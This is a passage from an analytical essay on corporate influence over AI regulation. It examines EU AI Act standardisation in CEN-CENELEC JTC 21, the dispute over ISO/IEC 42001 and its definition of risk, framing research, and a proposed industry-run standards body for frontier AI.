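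Lobbying after proposals are published also works. In another thesis, on the IASB's standards for financial instruments, Shields analysed responses to the board's proposals and found that all the major groups of respondents had influence, but only business influenced disclosure requirements, which set out what a company must reveal. A similar result in AI would be worrying, since many of the duties in AI standards concern logs and documentation.

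Much of the accounting research starts with subjects already on the agenda and with public letters, so it cannot show whether companies kept a subject such as leasing off the agenda for years, which would be the most valuable lobbying of all. The letters may still be a fair guide to who lobbied privately, because British companies that wrote to the Accounting Standards Board in the early 1990s were much more likely than others to use other methods too, such as private meetings with board members and staff. This makes Yackee's decision to look for private contacts among people who had sent comments more reasonable. The readers of accounts are the least studied group. Georgiou (2010) notes that few researchers have examined their lobbying, although standard-setters often justify decisions by appealing to these readers' interests.

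### How far this applies to AI

Officials writing rules for frontier models (the most capable ones) probably depend on developers' knowledge at least as much as the EPA depended on factory owners' knowledge, and perhaps more, since an outsider can measure a chimney's emissions without the owner's help. Sutton's arithmetic also applies to AI. A single clause can be worth millions to a developer, while each job applicant whom a hiring system might wrongly reject has little reason to study committee drafts.

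Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air-pollution rules, in 32 articles over 19 years. Public interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on the rules that got coverage and 1.4 on the rest, although their activity may have led to some of the coverage. By contrast, decisions about whether to regulate AI, and who should do it, now constantly make headlines, but the wording of a clause on data quality does not. The air-pollution rules may therefore be a better guide to what happens in JTC 21's working groups than to how AI gets onto the agenda.

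The decision-makers also differ between the US and Europe. An American agency can act on a persuasive phone call, while a European standard has to get past the Commission, a committee and the national bodies. A company that persuades one of these may still fail with another, but a company that only wants to block a standard has more places to try.

### How the EU handed the detail to standards bodies

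Under the New Approach, legislators are supposed to take the political decisions and leave only technical ones to standards bodies. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of an EU law on watercraft that sets maximum noise levels in decibels and leaves engineers to work out how to build a boat that quiet. The AI Act is much vaguer. In Galvagna's example, it requires a biometric identification system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". If a standard does not specify how many innocent people such a system may wrongly identify, each provider will decide for itself.

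Galvagna concluded that the draft law in effect delegated political decisions to standards bodies, which lacked the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. Most of the experts in JTC 21's working groups were company employees. She interviewed few people, partly because the committee's membership was not generally public, and she describes her findings as inconclusive. But her main point depends more on the text of the law than on the interviews. The word "appropriate" leaves the committee a political question to decide, which a noise limit in decibels would not.

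It is much less clear that companies brought this about. The Commission had long used the same legislative model for other products, and might well have applied it to AI without any input from companies. In that case, companies did not influence the choice, even if they asked for it and benefited from the opportunities it gave them during drafting. The delegation was also reversible. Galvagna suggested that the Commission could write "common specifications", its own technical rules, where the standards failed to protect fundamental rights.

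The choice of standards body may even have worked against large companies. The EU recognises three European standards organisations, and the Commission sent its 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. Companies can join ETSI directly and vote there, whereas in CEN and CENELEC the national bodies vote. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission had complained that decision-making in the European organisations, particularly ETSI, gave some multinationals too many votes. This is probably part of why it left ETSI out, though it does not show what any AI company wanted. Leaving ETSI out also limited only the companies' votes, since their employees could still join the working groups and write the text.

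### The AI companies' plan for a standards body of their own

In the United States, three of the largest AI developers have tried to create the venue themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testers would need scarce talent and a great deal of computing power.

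The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

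*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised reports from later that month, based on unnamed sources, that the companies had tentatively chosen that name and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had launched.

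The companies had reportedly first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nobody has shown that this advice helped defeat the order. If it did, it would be a striking case of a company keeping something off the agenda, at the expense of other AI companies.

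Smaller developers had their own objection. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was about who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. The worry is reasonable, because a testing requirement that costs every developer $20 million would be a minor expense for Google but might put a start-up out of business. Others, including Bill Gates, criticised self-regulation more generally.

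There is also a fair case for the plan. The three companies have the models, the computing power and many of the people who know how to test them. They could act while Congress was still debating, and a flawed testing regime might be better than none. Sceptics should therefore compare the plan with what would otherwise have existed at the time, which may have been very little.

Still, choosing this venue would settle several things before anyone drafted a standard. The founders would presumably decide who could join and how to divide votes. A body devoted to frontier models would probably concentrate on severe risks and leave out harms such as bias in hiring, which often come from ordinary systems. Its standards for certifying auditors would also affect how strictly people later applied its other rules. The choice of a body can give the same companies a role at every later stage, which is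 one reason to take the argument for agenda-setting seriously.

The comparison with FINRA makes the September plan look stronger than it was. FINRA is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it. The companies were planning a body without government oversight, and they had no obvious way to make a rival such as Meta join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July that design choices made then would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator could work. The largest change to the plan was probably the loss of federal backing, which the companies had not asked for.

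By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for a new regulator inside the Commerce Department that would oversee the evaluation of advanced models. The government would have the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the proposals as similar in structure but different in strictness, with one requiring approval before any advanced model's release. The White House had meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so outside auditing was set to begin without waiting for the new regulator.

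A private body could still shape what such a regulator does if it has tests ready first. Britain's AI Security Institute hopes its own work with developers will have a similar effect. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it explains that it does not want to mandate requirements, and that the best practice it helps to establish could later inform formal standards. A new regulator with a deadline would be tempted to adopt tests that the big developers already run, and much of its agenda would then come from work that no legislature had approved.

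## How the statement of a problem limits the answers

A company that cannot keep a subject off the agenda can still influence how others define the problem. Suppose a hiring system rejects disabled applicants more often than equally qualified applicants without a disability. "A fault in the training data" and "discrimination" may both be accurate descriptions of these rejections. A committee that treats them as a data fault will probably write clauses about collecting and checking data. If it treats them as discrimination, it may also ask how applicants can appeal, or whether employers should use the system at all.

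Framing means presenting some aspects of an issue as the problem and leaving out others. According to the communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), a frame also connects the chosen aspects in a way that promotes a particular interpretation, judgement or solution. Framing isn't always deliberate. An engineer who has spent ten years cleaning datasets may sincerely believe the problem is the data.

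Supplying information differs from framing because it adds a fact that the audience lacked, such as how often the system rejects disabled applicants. Persuasion changes people's answer to a question they are already asking. A company might persuade the committee that a gap of two percentage points between groups is tolerable, but framing had already led the committee to ask about the size of the gap. Agenda-setting is a stage that ends with a decision, whereas people can frame an issue before and after it. In practice these activities mix. A company that provides accurate figures on error rates but none on appeals both informs the committee and frames the issue.

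### Framing before, during and after drafting

Companies have used the idea of open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, as a frame at more than one stage. In 2021 Google told the Commission that such software was critical to AI innovation, and asked it to make clear that the AI Act did not cover it. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, apart from high-risk systems and a few other kinds. Many independent developers also wanted an exemption, so it may not have resulted from Google's request. Meta later described its Llama models as "open source", and several news outlets repeated the term although critics disputed it. Yew and Judge point out that this language could help Meta qualify for lighter duties. If it did, framing would have changed the effect of the Act after its text was adopted.

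Companies can also frame a subject during drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, described this process in an interview for *Bias baked in*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In Shrishak's account, a working group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it, and the others then discuss the subject in its terms.

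Framing therefore cannot simply be counted as part of agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues counted it that way, which is one reason agenda-setting looked so important in their interviews. An early frame has an advantage because everyone who later works on the subject inherits it, but they can also reject it.

### Three attempts to measure it

Baumgartner and Mahoney note in *The Two Faces of Framing* (2007) that policy depends on how policymakers and the public collectively understand an issue. A lobbyist can choose how to describe the issue, but no single lobbyist controls that collective understanding, so the effect of any one company's framing is hard to isolate.

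An experiment avoids part of the difficulty, because the researchers decide who sees which frame. In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). Each email contained a story about AI, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. Each legislator received one of the six versions at random. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

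The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on links to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the background-only emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well. These increases are relative, so if 5% of legislators responded to the background alone (an invented figure), 6.7% would respond to a story. The two frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff's 2024 article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, adds that this was true regardless of party.

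This result is mildly encouraging for critics of the AI industry, since a story about a wrongful arrest got as much attention as one about competition with China. But the experiment measured engagement with emails, so it could not show whether legislators went on to write bills subsidising AI companies or restricting facial recognition. The emails also came from a think tank, and legislators might have been more suspicious of the same words from a company. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws responded significantly more often. Perhaps newcomers to a subject are easier to influence, which would favour early lobbying, or perhaps they had more to learn.

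The political scientists Boräng and Naurin (2015) studied people closer to a decision. They asked when European Commission officials see a proposal in the same terms as lobbyists do, a match they call frame congruence. They used 144 face-to-face interviews with officials and lobbyists about 55 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010.

They argue that civil society benefits when many affected groups take part, because a company then finds it harder to promote a self-serving frame. They expect media coverage to help business, which dominates the coverage of EU proposals. But companies were not always ahead. At one level of media coverage, the model gave civil society groups a 0.46 probability of sharing a frame with the official, against 0.13 for business lobbyists. In AI standards, far fewer groups follow a JTC 21 working group than a major EU law, which should help companies, but the press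 also pays it little attention, which should hurt them.

A lobbyist and an official may share a frame because the official already held the view or because the lobbyist copied it, so a shared frame doesn't prove that the lobbyist had influence. Klüver, Mahoney and Opper (2015), in *Framing in context*, give good reason to take copying seriously. They studied how more than 3,000 interest groups framed 44 policy debates while the Commission was preparing its proposals. Campaign groups were more likely to emphasise public concerns such as the environment or human rights, while companies and groups representing an economic sector leaned towards economic arguments. But interest groups also made more arguments about the public good when the environment, justice or health department was in charge of the proposal, and more economic arguments when the trade, competition or agriculture department was.

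A company's stated frame can therefore be a poor guide to what it wants. The choice of lead department, which is made at the agenda-setting stage, also affects which arguments officials hear later. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department. If the justice department had been in charge of AI standards, companies would probably have said more about rights, though they might have asked for the same clauses. The study measured which frames groups chose, not whether they worked.

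### Whose risk counts

The clearest AI example is the conflict between two meanings of "risk" that helped to rule out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" on the objectives of the organisation using the standard. That effect can be good or bad, so the organisation weighs a chance of higher sales together with a chance of a lawsuit. In the AI Act, risk concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

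Suppose the provider of the hiring system discovers that it wrongly screens out 400 disabled applicants a year. Fixing it would cost €600,000 a year. The provider puts the chance of a lawsuit at 5% a year and the cost of losing one at €4 million, which is an expected loss of €200,000 a year. If risk means risk to the organisation, the provider can reasonably leave the system alone, because the fix costs three times as much as the expected loss it would prevent. The harm to the 400 applicants counts only because it might lead to a lawsuit. If applicants can never find out why the system rejected them, a lawsuit becomes less likely and the "risk" goes down, although just as many people lose their chance of a job.

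Under the Act's definition, the provider has to start from the harm to the 400 applicants, which is serious and almost certain to recur next year. The provider may compare different ways of reducing that harm, and cost may affect which one it picks, but it cannot count its own revenue as offsetting the harm. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and standards writers still have to argue about what that means.

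An anonymous expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 made the same objection, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". That is a fair description of what the definition permits. A firm can reasonably weigh its own gains and losses when it manages its own affairs. The problem is that the definition also lets the firm choose whether its objectives include the fair treatment of applicants.

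People began to object once a law was on the way. In 2023 the Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, concluded that important elements of the international work did not fully match the AI Act's requirements. In JTC 21, the definition of risk became a problem alongside a longer fight over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That fight delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. In January 2025 the Commission confirmed the objection in a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory.

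According to the anonymous expert, nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition "until we saw this in a regulatory frame". This is one person's recollection, but it is easy to believe. ISO and IEC expect their standards to use the common definition, so the AI committee inherited it. The committee's standards were voluntary, and many contained recommendations rather than requirements. The groups most likely to object were also largely absent. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, and a consumer advocate estimated that doing so would double the resources they need. In terms of Sutton's formula for lobbying, an objection would have required a lot of resources and gained very little before the AI Act increased the potential gain.

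Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that multinationals framed the European standards by "holding the pen" at ISO and IEC. The evidence supports this only in part. Company employees edited several of the international texts, but ISO's definition of risk is older than its AI standards, and SC 42 would probably have used it whoever edited them. The expert also described a "big push" from large American companies to have JTC 21 use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, but it failed.

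### Whether "AI safety" language favours voluntary rules

Yew and Judge's broader argument about the language of AI safety builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that file-sharing companies used software design to reduce the burden the law placed on them. Yew and Judge think AI companies' safety techniques can similarly reduce the burden of laws that do not exist yet, by directing officials' attention towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

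Yew and Judge's best example is safety evaluations. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached some dangerous capability, and they describe these tests as rigorous. When legislators propose binding rules, the same companies may stress how young the science is. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had argued in 2023 that governments should put their efforts into improving evaluations. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the tests are treated as good enough to justify self-regulation but too immature for law, so the answer is always more research.

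The two positions conflict less than this suggests. A test might be good enough for a company, which can revise it next month, but not for a statute, which a legislature may need years to amend. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail, and they want regulators to keep technical experts. They document what companies asked for, which is not enough to show that legislators would have written stricter laws if companies had talked about AI differently.

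Evaluations are also compatible with binding law, as the proposals before Congress for a new AI regulator show. The argument is stronger on what such a law would leave out. A test of whether a model can help somebody build a weapon does not show who labelled the training data, what they earned or whether anyone agreed to the use of their work. Yew and Judge similarly argue that companies present methods in which one AI system supervises another as needing little human involvement. This draws attention away from the workers the systems rely on and can make it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Deepak P. (2024) went further in *AI Safety*, warning that the term could give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety".

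Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for similar effects in what US senators said. Leach coded about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Witnesses from the technology industry repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies' work on it served national values. Senators often agreed. These beliefs make some policies look sensible and others hopeless. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

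In at least one case, a senator seems to have repeated an industry claim without its qualification. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". In another of Leach's examples, the senator spoke first. Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and NVIDIA's William Dally used the same image two hearings later. A large promise also came from an academic, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

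Leach picked representative quotations and did not count how often each belief came up, so the study cannot show how far industry witnesses changed senators' minds. Leach also counts ten industry participants out of 16 in one place but gives a total of 21 witnesses in another, so industry's share was either 63% or 48%. Blumenthal may simply have been making a fairly good prediction about the pause. He had also heard from supporters of a pause, since two of the witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a public letter calling for one.

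### The case for technical framing

The main defence of technical framing is that it makes a duty testable. An auditor can do little with an instruction to treat applicants fairly. Suppose a standard instead requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.70 and the system fails. The European Commission applies similar reasoning to harmonised standards. Its checklist asks for tests that demonstrate compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner", and for requirements about the product's design and properties rather than the provider's competence or resources.

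The defence is convincing when a standard sets a result, as the 80% rule does, but much weaker when a standard only prescribes steps. Shrishak worries that a company could carry out every step for finding and correcting bias, comply with the law, and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed that standards bodies tend to focus on process and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

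Technical measures can make compliance with a duty harder to test. In its 2021 comments on the draft AI Act, Google asked for privacy-enhancing technologies to be prioritized, such as methods that train a model on data that stays on users' devices. Google itself said these would make it difficult to demonstrate compliance with the draft's dataset requirements, because the company would not have direct access to the data.

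Even a good test settles some questions by leaving them out. Using the 80% rule to test screening software assumes that software should be screening applicants at all. A committee could spend months arguing whether the figure should be 80% or 90%, and a company that sells screening software might accept either.

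## Writing the text inside a standards committee

Suppose a committee has agreed that its standard will cover unequal rejection rates in hiring software, and its experts now have to write the clause. One expert might propose "The provider shall correct any selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate". Another might prefer "The provider should consider differences between groups where appropriate". Both clauses fit the agreed scope and treat the problem as something to measure. But in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a provider could ignore the second clause and still claim to follow the standard.

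### Why drafting might be the decisive stage

One reason to think industry shapes standards during drafting is that a standard's scope leaves much undecided. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, said standardisation was "arguably" where the real rule-making would occur.

A committee can also leave the hard choices open, however. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts, found that standards bodies avoid difficult choices about values by keeping their texts general. One expert said that the requirements planned for JTC 21's main standard, the AI trustworthiness framework, were "not precise enough to tell you exactly how high a threshold should be". Galvagna's paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute had predicted that the standards were unlikely to settle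 the law's hardest political questions. If so, providers and auditors will settle them later, and influence over implementation becomes more valuable. (A company may of course have worked hard during drafting to get a clause that settles nothing.)

Very few people write the standards. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five do the writing. Someone who writes a fifth of the clauses has a great deal of control over the first version. But the other experts, the national bodies and the Commission all have to accept the text, so a company gains little by writing a clause they will reject. The writer's advantage is probably largest on points that look minor, because reviewers who are short of time will focus on the clauses that look important.

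Consensus is also thought to favour people who can keep attending meetings. Gornet's interviewees described it as broad agreement without strong or sustained opposition. One of them put "broad" at roughly two-thirds, but there is no fixed rule. An objection has to last, so somebody has to keep attending, sometimes for years. *Generative AI and international standardization* argues that full-time standards experts know the procedures better and can more easily advance their employer's agenda. People from civil society often fit the meetings around other work, and one non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

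The consensus rule also lets a small, stubborn minority hold up a large company. It makes blocking a clause easier than inserting one, so it favours whoever prefers no clause, which isn't always the company. Without a harmonised standard, the AI Act still applies and providers have to demonstrate compliance on their own, unless legislators postpone the law, as they have done.

The last part of the argument is over single words, such as "shall", which marks a requirement, and "should", which marks a recommendation. An expert who worked in both JTC 21 and SC 42, the international committee, said that requirements "cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying often kept the international texts to recommendations. Lobbying for recommendations can backfire in a European harmonised standard, because only requirements help to give a company the presumption of conformity. If a company turned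 every "shall" into "should", the Commission would have no reason to cite the standard. The words after "shall" matter too, because a provider could meet the requirement "The provider shall consider testing for bias" with a short conversation.

### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN says JTC 21 has over 300 experts, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,000, including the national bodies. There is no public list of these people and their employers. Attempts to work out whom they represent have produced very different results.

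| Source | People counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people linked to JTC 21 | Online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| JTC 21 questionnaire of March 2025, cited by the European Commission | Experts who replied (number not given) | Survey of members | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |
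| Gornet | 218 people registered in Working Group 4 | Official membership list, with employers looked up online | Three in four from the private sector |

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added others whom colleagues' posts clearly described as members. The resulting list is incomplete, as the organisation acknowledged, and probably biased toward consultants, although it saw no reason to assume a bias. Consultants sell their knowledge of standards, so they have much more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership. One of Gornet's interviewees listed advertising on LinkedIn among the benefits of taking part.

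The questionnaire came from JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, which a trade union representative leads. The Commission cited the result in its reply to the Ombudsman without giving the response rate or the share of each group. Experts who care about representation may also have been more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

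Different categories could explain much of this conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% consists of 54 company employees and 24 consultants. Company employees alone make up 38% of the 143 people. If the questionnaire allowed consultants to describe themselves as independents, 62% of the same 143 people would count as non-industry, and both headline figures would be right.

Gornet had the best source, an official list, but it covered only one of the five working groups. She also counted everyone outside government and universities as private, which puts a trade union official in the same category as a Microsoft engineer. Almost a third of the 218 people she counted were from multinational companies. The three counts are therefore consistent with companies being the largest group in JTC 21 but not a majority.

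Corporate Europe Observatory's count does not support the claim in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) that major US technology and consulting companies often form the majority of participants. Nearly a quarter of the company employees it counted, about 13 people, worked for US corporations. Adding every consultant, of any nationality, brings the total to 37, or 26% of the 143 people counted. The claim may still be true of particular meetings, since one JTC 21 expert recalled having been "the only European in the room".

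These figures measure participation, but a registered member may never read a draft. Civil society's small numbers may understate its activity. The European Commission (2025) named ANEC, ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active participants, and said that such groups were much more involved than in other product safety work.

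Companies have a clearer majority in the mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three that publish their membership. In the French committee, more than half the members were from industry, 18% were academics and researchers, and 4% were from civil society. The British committee had 89 members, more than half of them from industry and two from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and there were more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations. CEN and CENELEC weight votes by country, so a majority in the French committee counts for more than a majority in a small country's committee. But these are only three of 34 national memberships, and committees that don't publish their membership may differ.

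### How companies get their wording into the text

A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One experienced expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Having employees in several delegations helps a company most in working groups, where nobody counts votes and a convenor has to judge how much people agree. It helps less in a formal ballot, where each employee still has to persuade a whole national committee.

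Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The head of a delegation must defend the position agreed by the national committee, so Microsoft can't decide a country's vote this way. But the employee has some freedom when a discussion raises points the committee had not expected, which Gornet's interviewees said happens often.

Consultants make it harder to tell whose interests are represented, because participants in JTC 21 meetings hear an expert's name and country but not the client's name. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is. Consultants also have interests of their own. Some of Gornet's interviewees sell advice on the standards they help to write,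 and a complicated standard brings in more work than a simple one.

Companies can also seek to have their staff appointed as editors or convenors. An editor collects the comments on a draft and directs the rewriting, while a convenor runs the working group and decides when it has reached consensus. An editor who receives 300 comments can often choose between two acceptable wordings. These jobs are open to others too, as Small Business Standards' leadership of Working Group 2 shows. The head of one small company told Gornet that after it took the lead on a subject, "the balance of power changed between us and the big groups". The company then offered to help the big groups comply.

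When a company submits its internal policy as a first draft, it may gain both an early say in how others see the subject and an advantage over its competitors. If the policy becomes the standard, the company already complies, while its competitors have to change what they do. Gornet's interviewees described a subtler tactic, in which an expert words a requirement so that the company's product meets it, although a standard never requires a particular product.

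Such a clause can be very hard to trace afterwards. One expert told Gornet that they used to cite sources in their proposals, until a colleague warned that opponents would search the sources for something to discredit the text. The finished standard gives requirements without explaining where they came from.

The biggest shortcut in writing a European standard is to reuse an international text. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's slides on producing standards in two years rather than three to five put adopting or adapting ISO and IEC standards first. An agreement between CEN and ISO also gives international texts priority where they meet European needs. Kilian and colleagues report that by early 2025, about two-thirds of JTC 21's projects built on international standards or were joint projects with ISO and IEC. Someone who shaped a text in SC 42 may therefore have done much of the European drafting before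 JTC 21 began.

Companies appear to be stronger in SC 42 than in JTC 21. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. JTC 21's public dashboard named editors for seven of the international standards it was using, and six of those editors represented companies. People who had worked in both committees described SC 42, the international one, as almost entirely Big Tech.

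There are no recent membership figures to check this against. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study in which industry and consultants made up half the participants, but the study is almost no help in judging SC 42 because, as Gornet points out, its data come from the late 1990s and from ISO's committee on environmental management.

Reuse also saves time, and having one set of rules for several markets helps small exporters that could not afford to meet a different set in each.

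### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, is the best available test of how much this kind of head start helps. SC 42 completed the standard in 2023, the same year the Commission requested a European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text also became JTC 21's editor for the European one.

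The experts who resisted the American companies' push for ISO/IEC 42001 objected to its definition of risk and also thought it covered the wrong subject. Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said it "refers to an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act refers to products". A company could have clear policies, trained staff and an annual management review, and still sell a hiring tool that nobody had tested properly.

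After more than a year of argument, the experts agreed to write a European standard. They would go through the material line by line, keeping to the international text where they could and departing from it where the AI Act required. The Commission took the same view when it ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, and one of Gornet's interviewees recalled a similar warning about Article 9, on risk management.

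On 14 October 2025, according to ETUC, Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on the draft that became EN 18286.

The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 had almost every advantage in drafting, including a finished text, an experienced editor and a deadline that favoured reuse. They still lost, which is strong evidence against the idea that whoever writes first wins. But the experts who opposed them had the support of the Commission, which could refuse to cite the standard. Without citation, a quality management standard would not have carried the presumption of conformity and would have been of little use to anybody. The Commission could use this power only at the implementation stage, but the prospect of a refusal changed the text during drafting. In SC 42, where no outside body has such a veto, nobody had even challenged the definition of risk.

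The defeat may also have been less complete than it looks. Going line by line allowed any part of ISO/IEC 42001 that did not conflict with the Act to survive, which would leave companies already following that standard with less to change. Comparing the two published standards would show how much survived, but not who argued for keeping it. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that Big Tech wanted the delay itself, because it prefers to keep the work at international level. They offered no direct evidence, and a sincere disagreement about a management standard could easily last a year.

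The trustworthiness framework had a similar history. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry initially opposed it and that the Commission's support helped it start. Another said the proposal's two paragraphs took two years to write. By these accounts, companies could slow the project but could not stop it once the Commission, which had ordered the standards, wanted it.

### What wins in committees

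In *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (1990), Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu examined how committees chose between competing technologies, long before such committees worked on AI. The winning side tended to have larger firms behind it and to have submitted more written contributions. This supports two of the mechanisms above, the influence of large companies and the value of submitting text. However, large firms may also back technologies that would have won anyway, so the pattern does not prove that firm size or written contributions changed the result.

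Their committees also had a different job from those writing AI standards. When two firms want different plugs, the committee has to pick one, and most users care mainly that everyone has the same plug. Job applicants have much more at stake in an AI standard's clause on bias. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw make a similar distinction in a report described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They think the European process works well for product compatibility and basic health and safety, but lets well-resourced companies shape standards on fundamental rights in their own interests.

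Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) found that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, slowed down between 1993 and 2003 as the internet became commercial. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard. If the same is true of JTC 21, such conflicts could explain its delays without any deliberate plan to stall, because companies with a lot of money at stake will argue for longer even when all of them want a standard.

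The closest we have to direct observation of how committees write AI standards is a set of interviews that Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman conducted between April and October 2024 with people from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, adds that experts from all groups found the process hard to understand and agreed that it had too few people.

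The interviews also suggest that alliances within the committee cross the line between industry and everyone else. Small companies ally with one another, and civil society experts ally with academics and small firms. "We collude sometimes," one expert said of these informal strategy talks. The alliances change from one clause to the next. A company that makes medical scanners may want a strict test that its product already passes, while a company that sells general-purpose software wants no test. With 16 interviews, Gornet can show that these tactics exist but not how often they succeed.

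Smaller companies mostly take little part in writing AI standards. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that build AI, with between five and 4,000 employees, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Only a small fraction took an active part. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly", because they lacked the people and the knowledge. Several thought the process favoured large corporations, and some called the discussions "one-sided". They worried that only large companies would be able to afford to follow the resulting standards.

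The cost of complying helps explain start-ups' absence from the committees. Some providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. A start-up with fewer than 20 employees that is already spending this much money and time is unlikely to also send an engineer to committee meetings.

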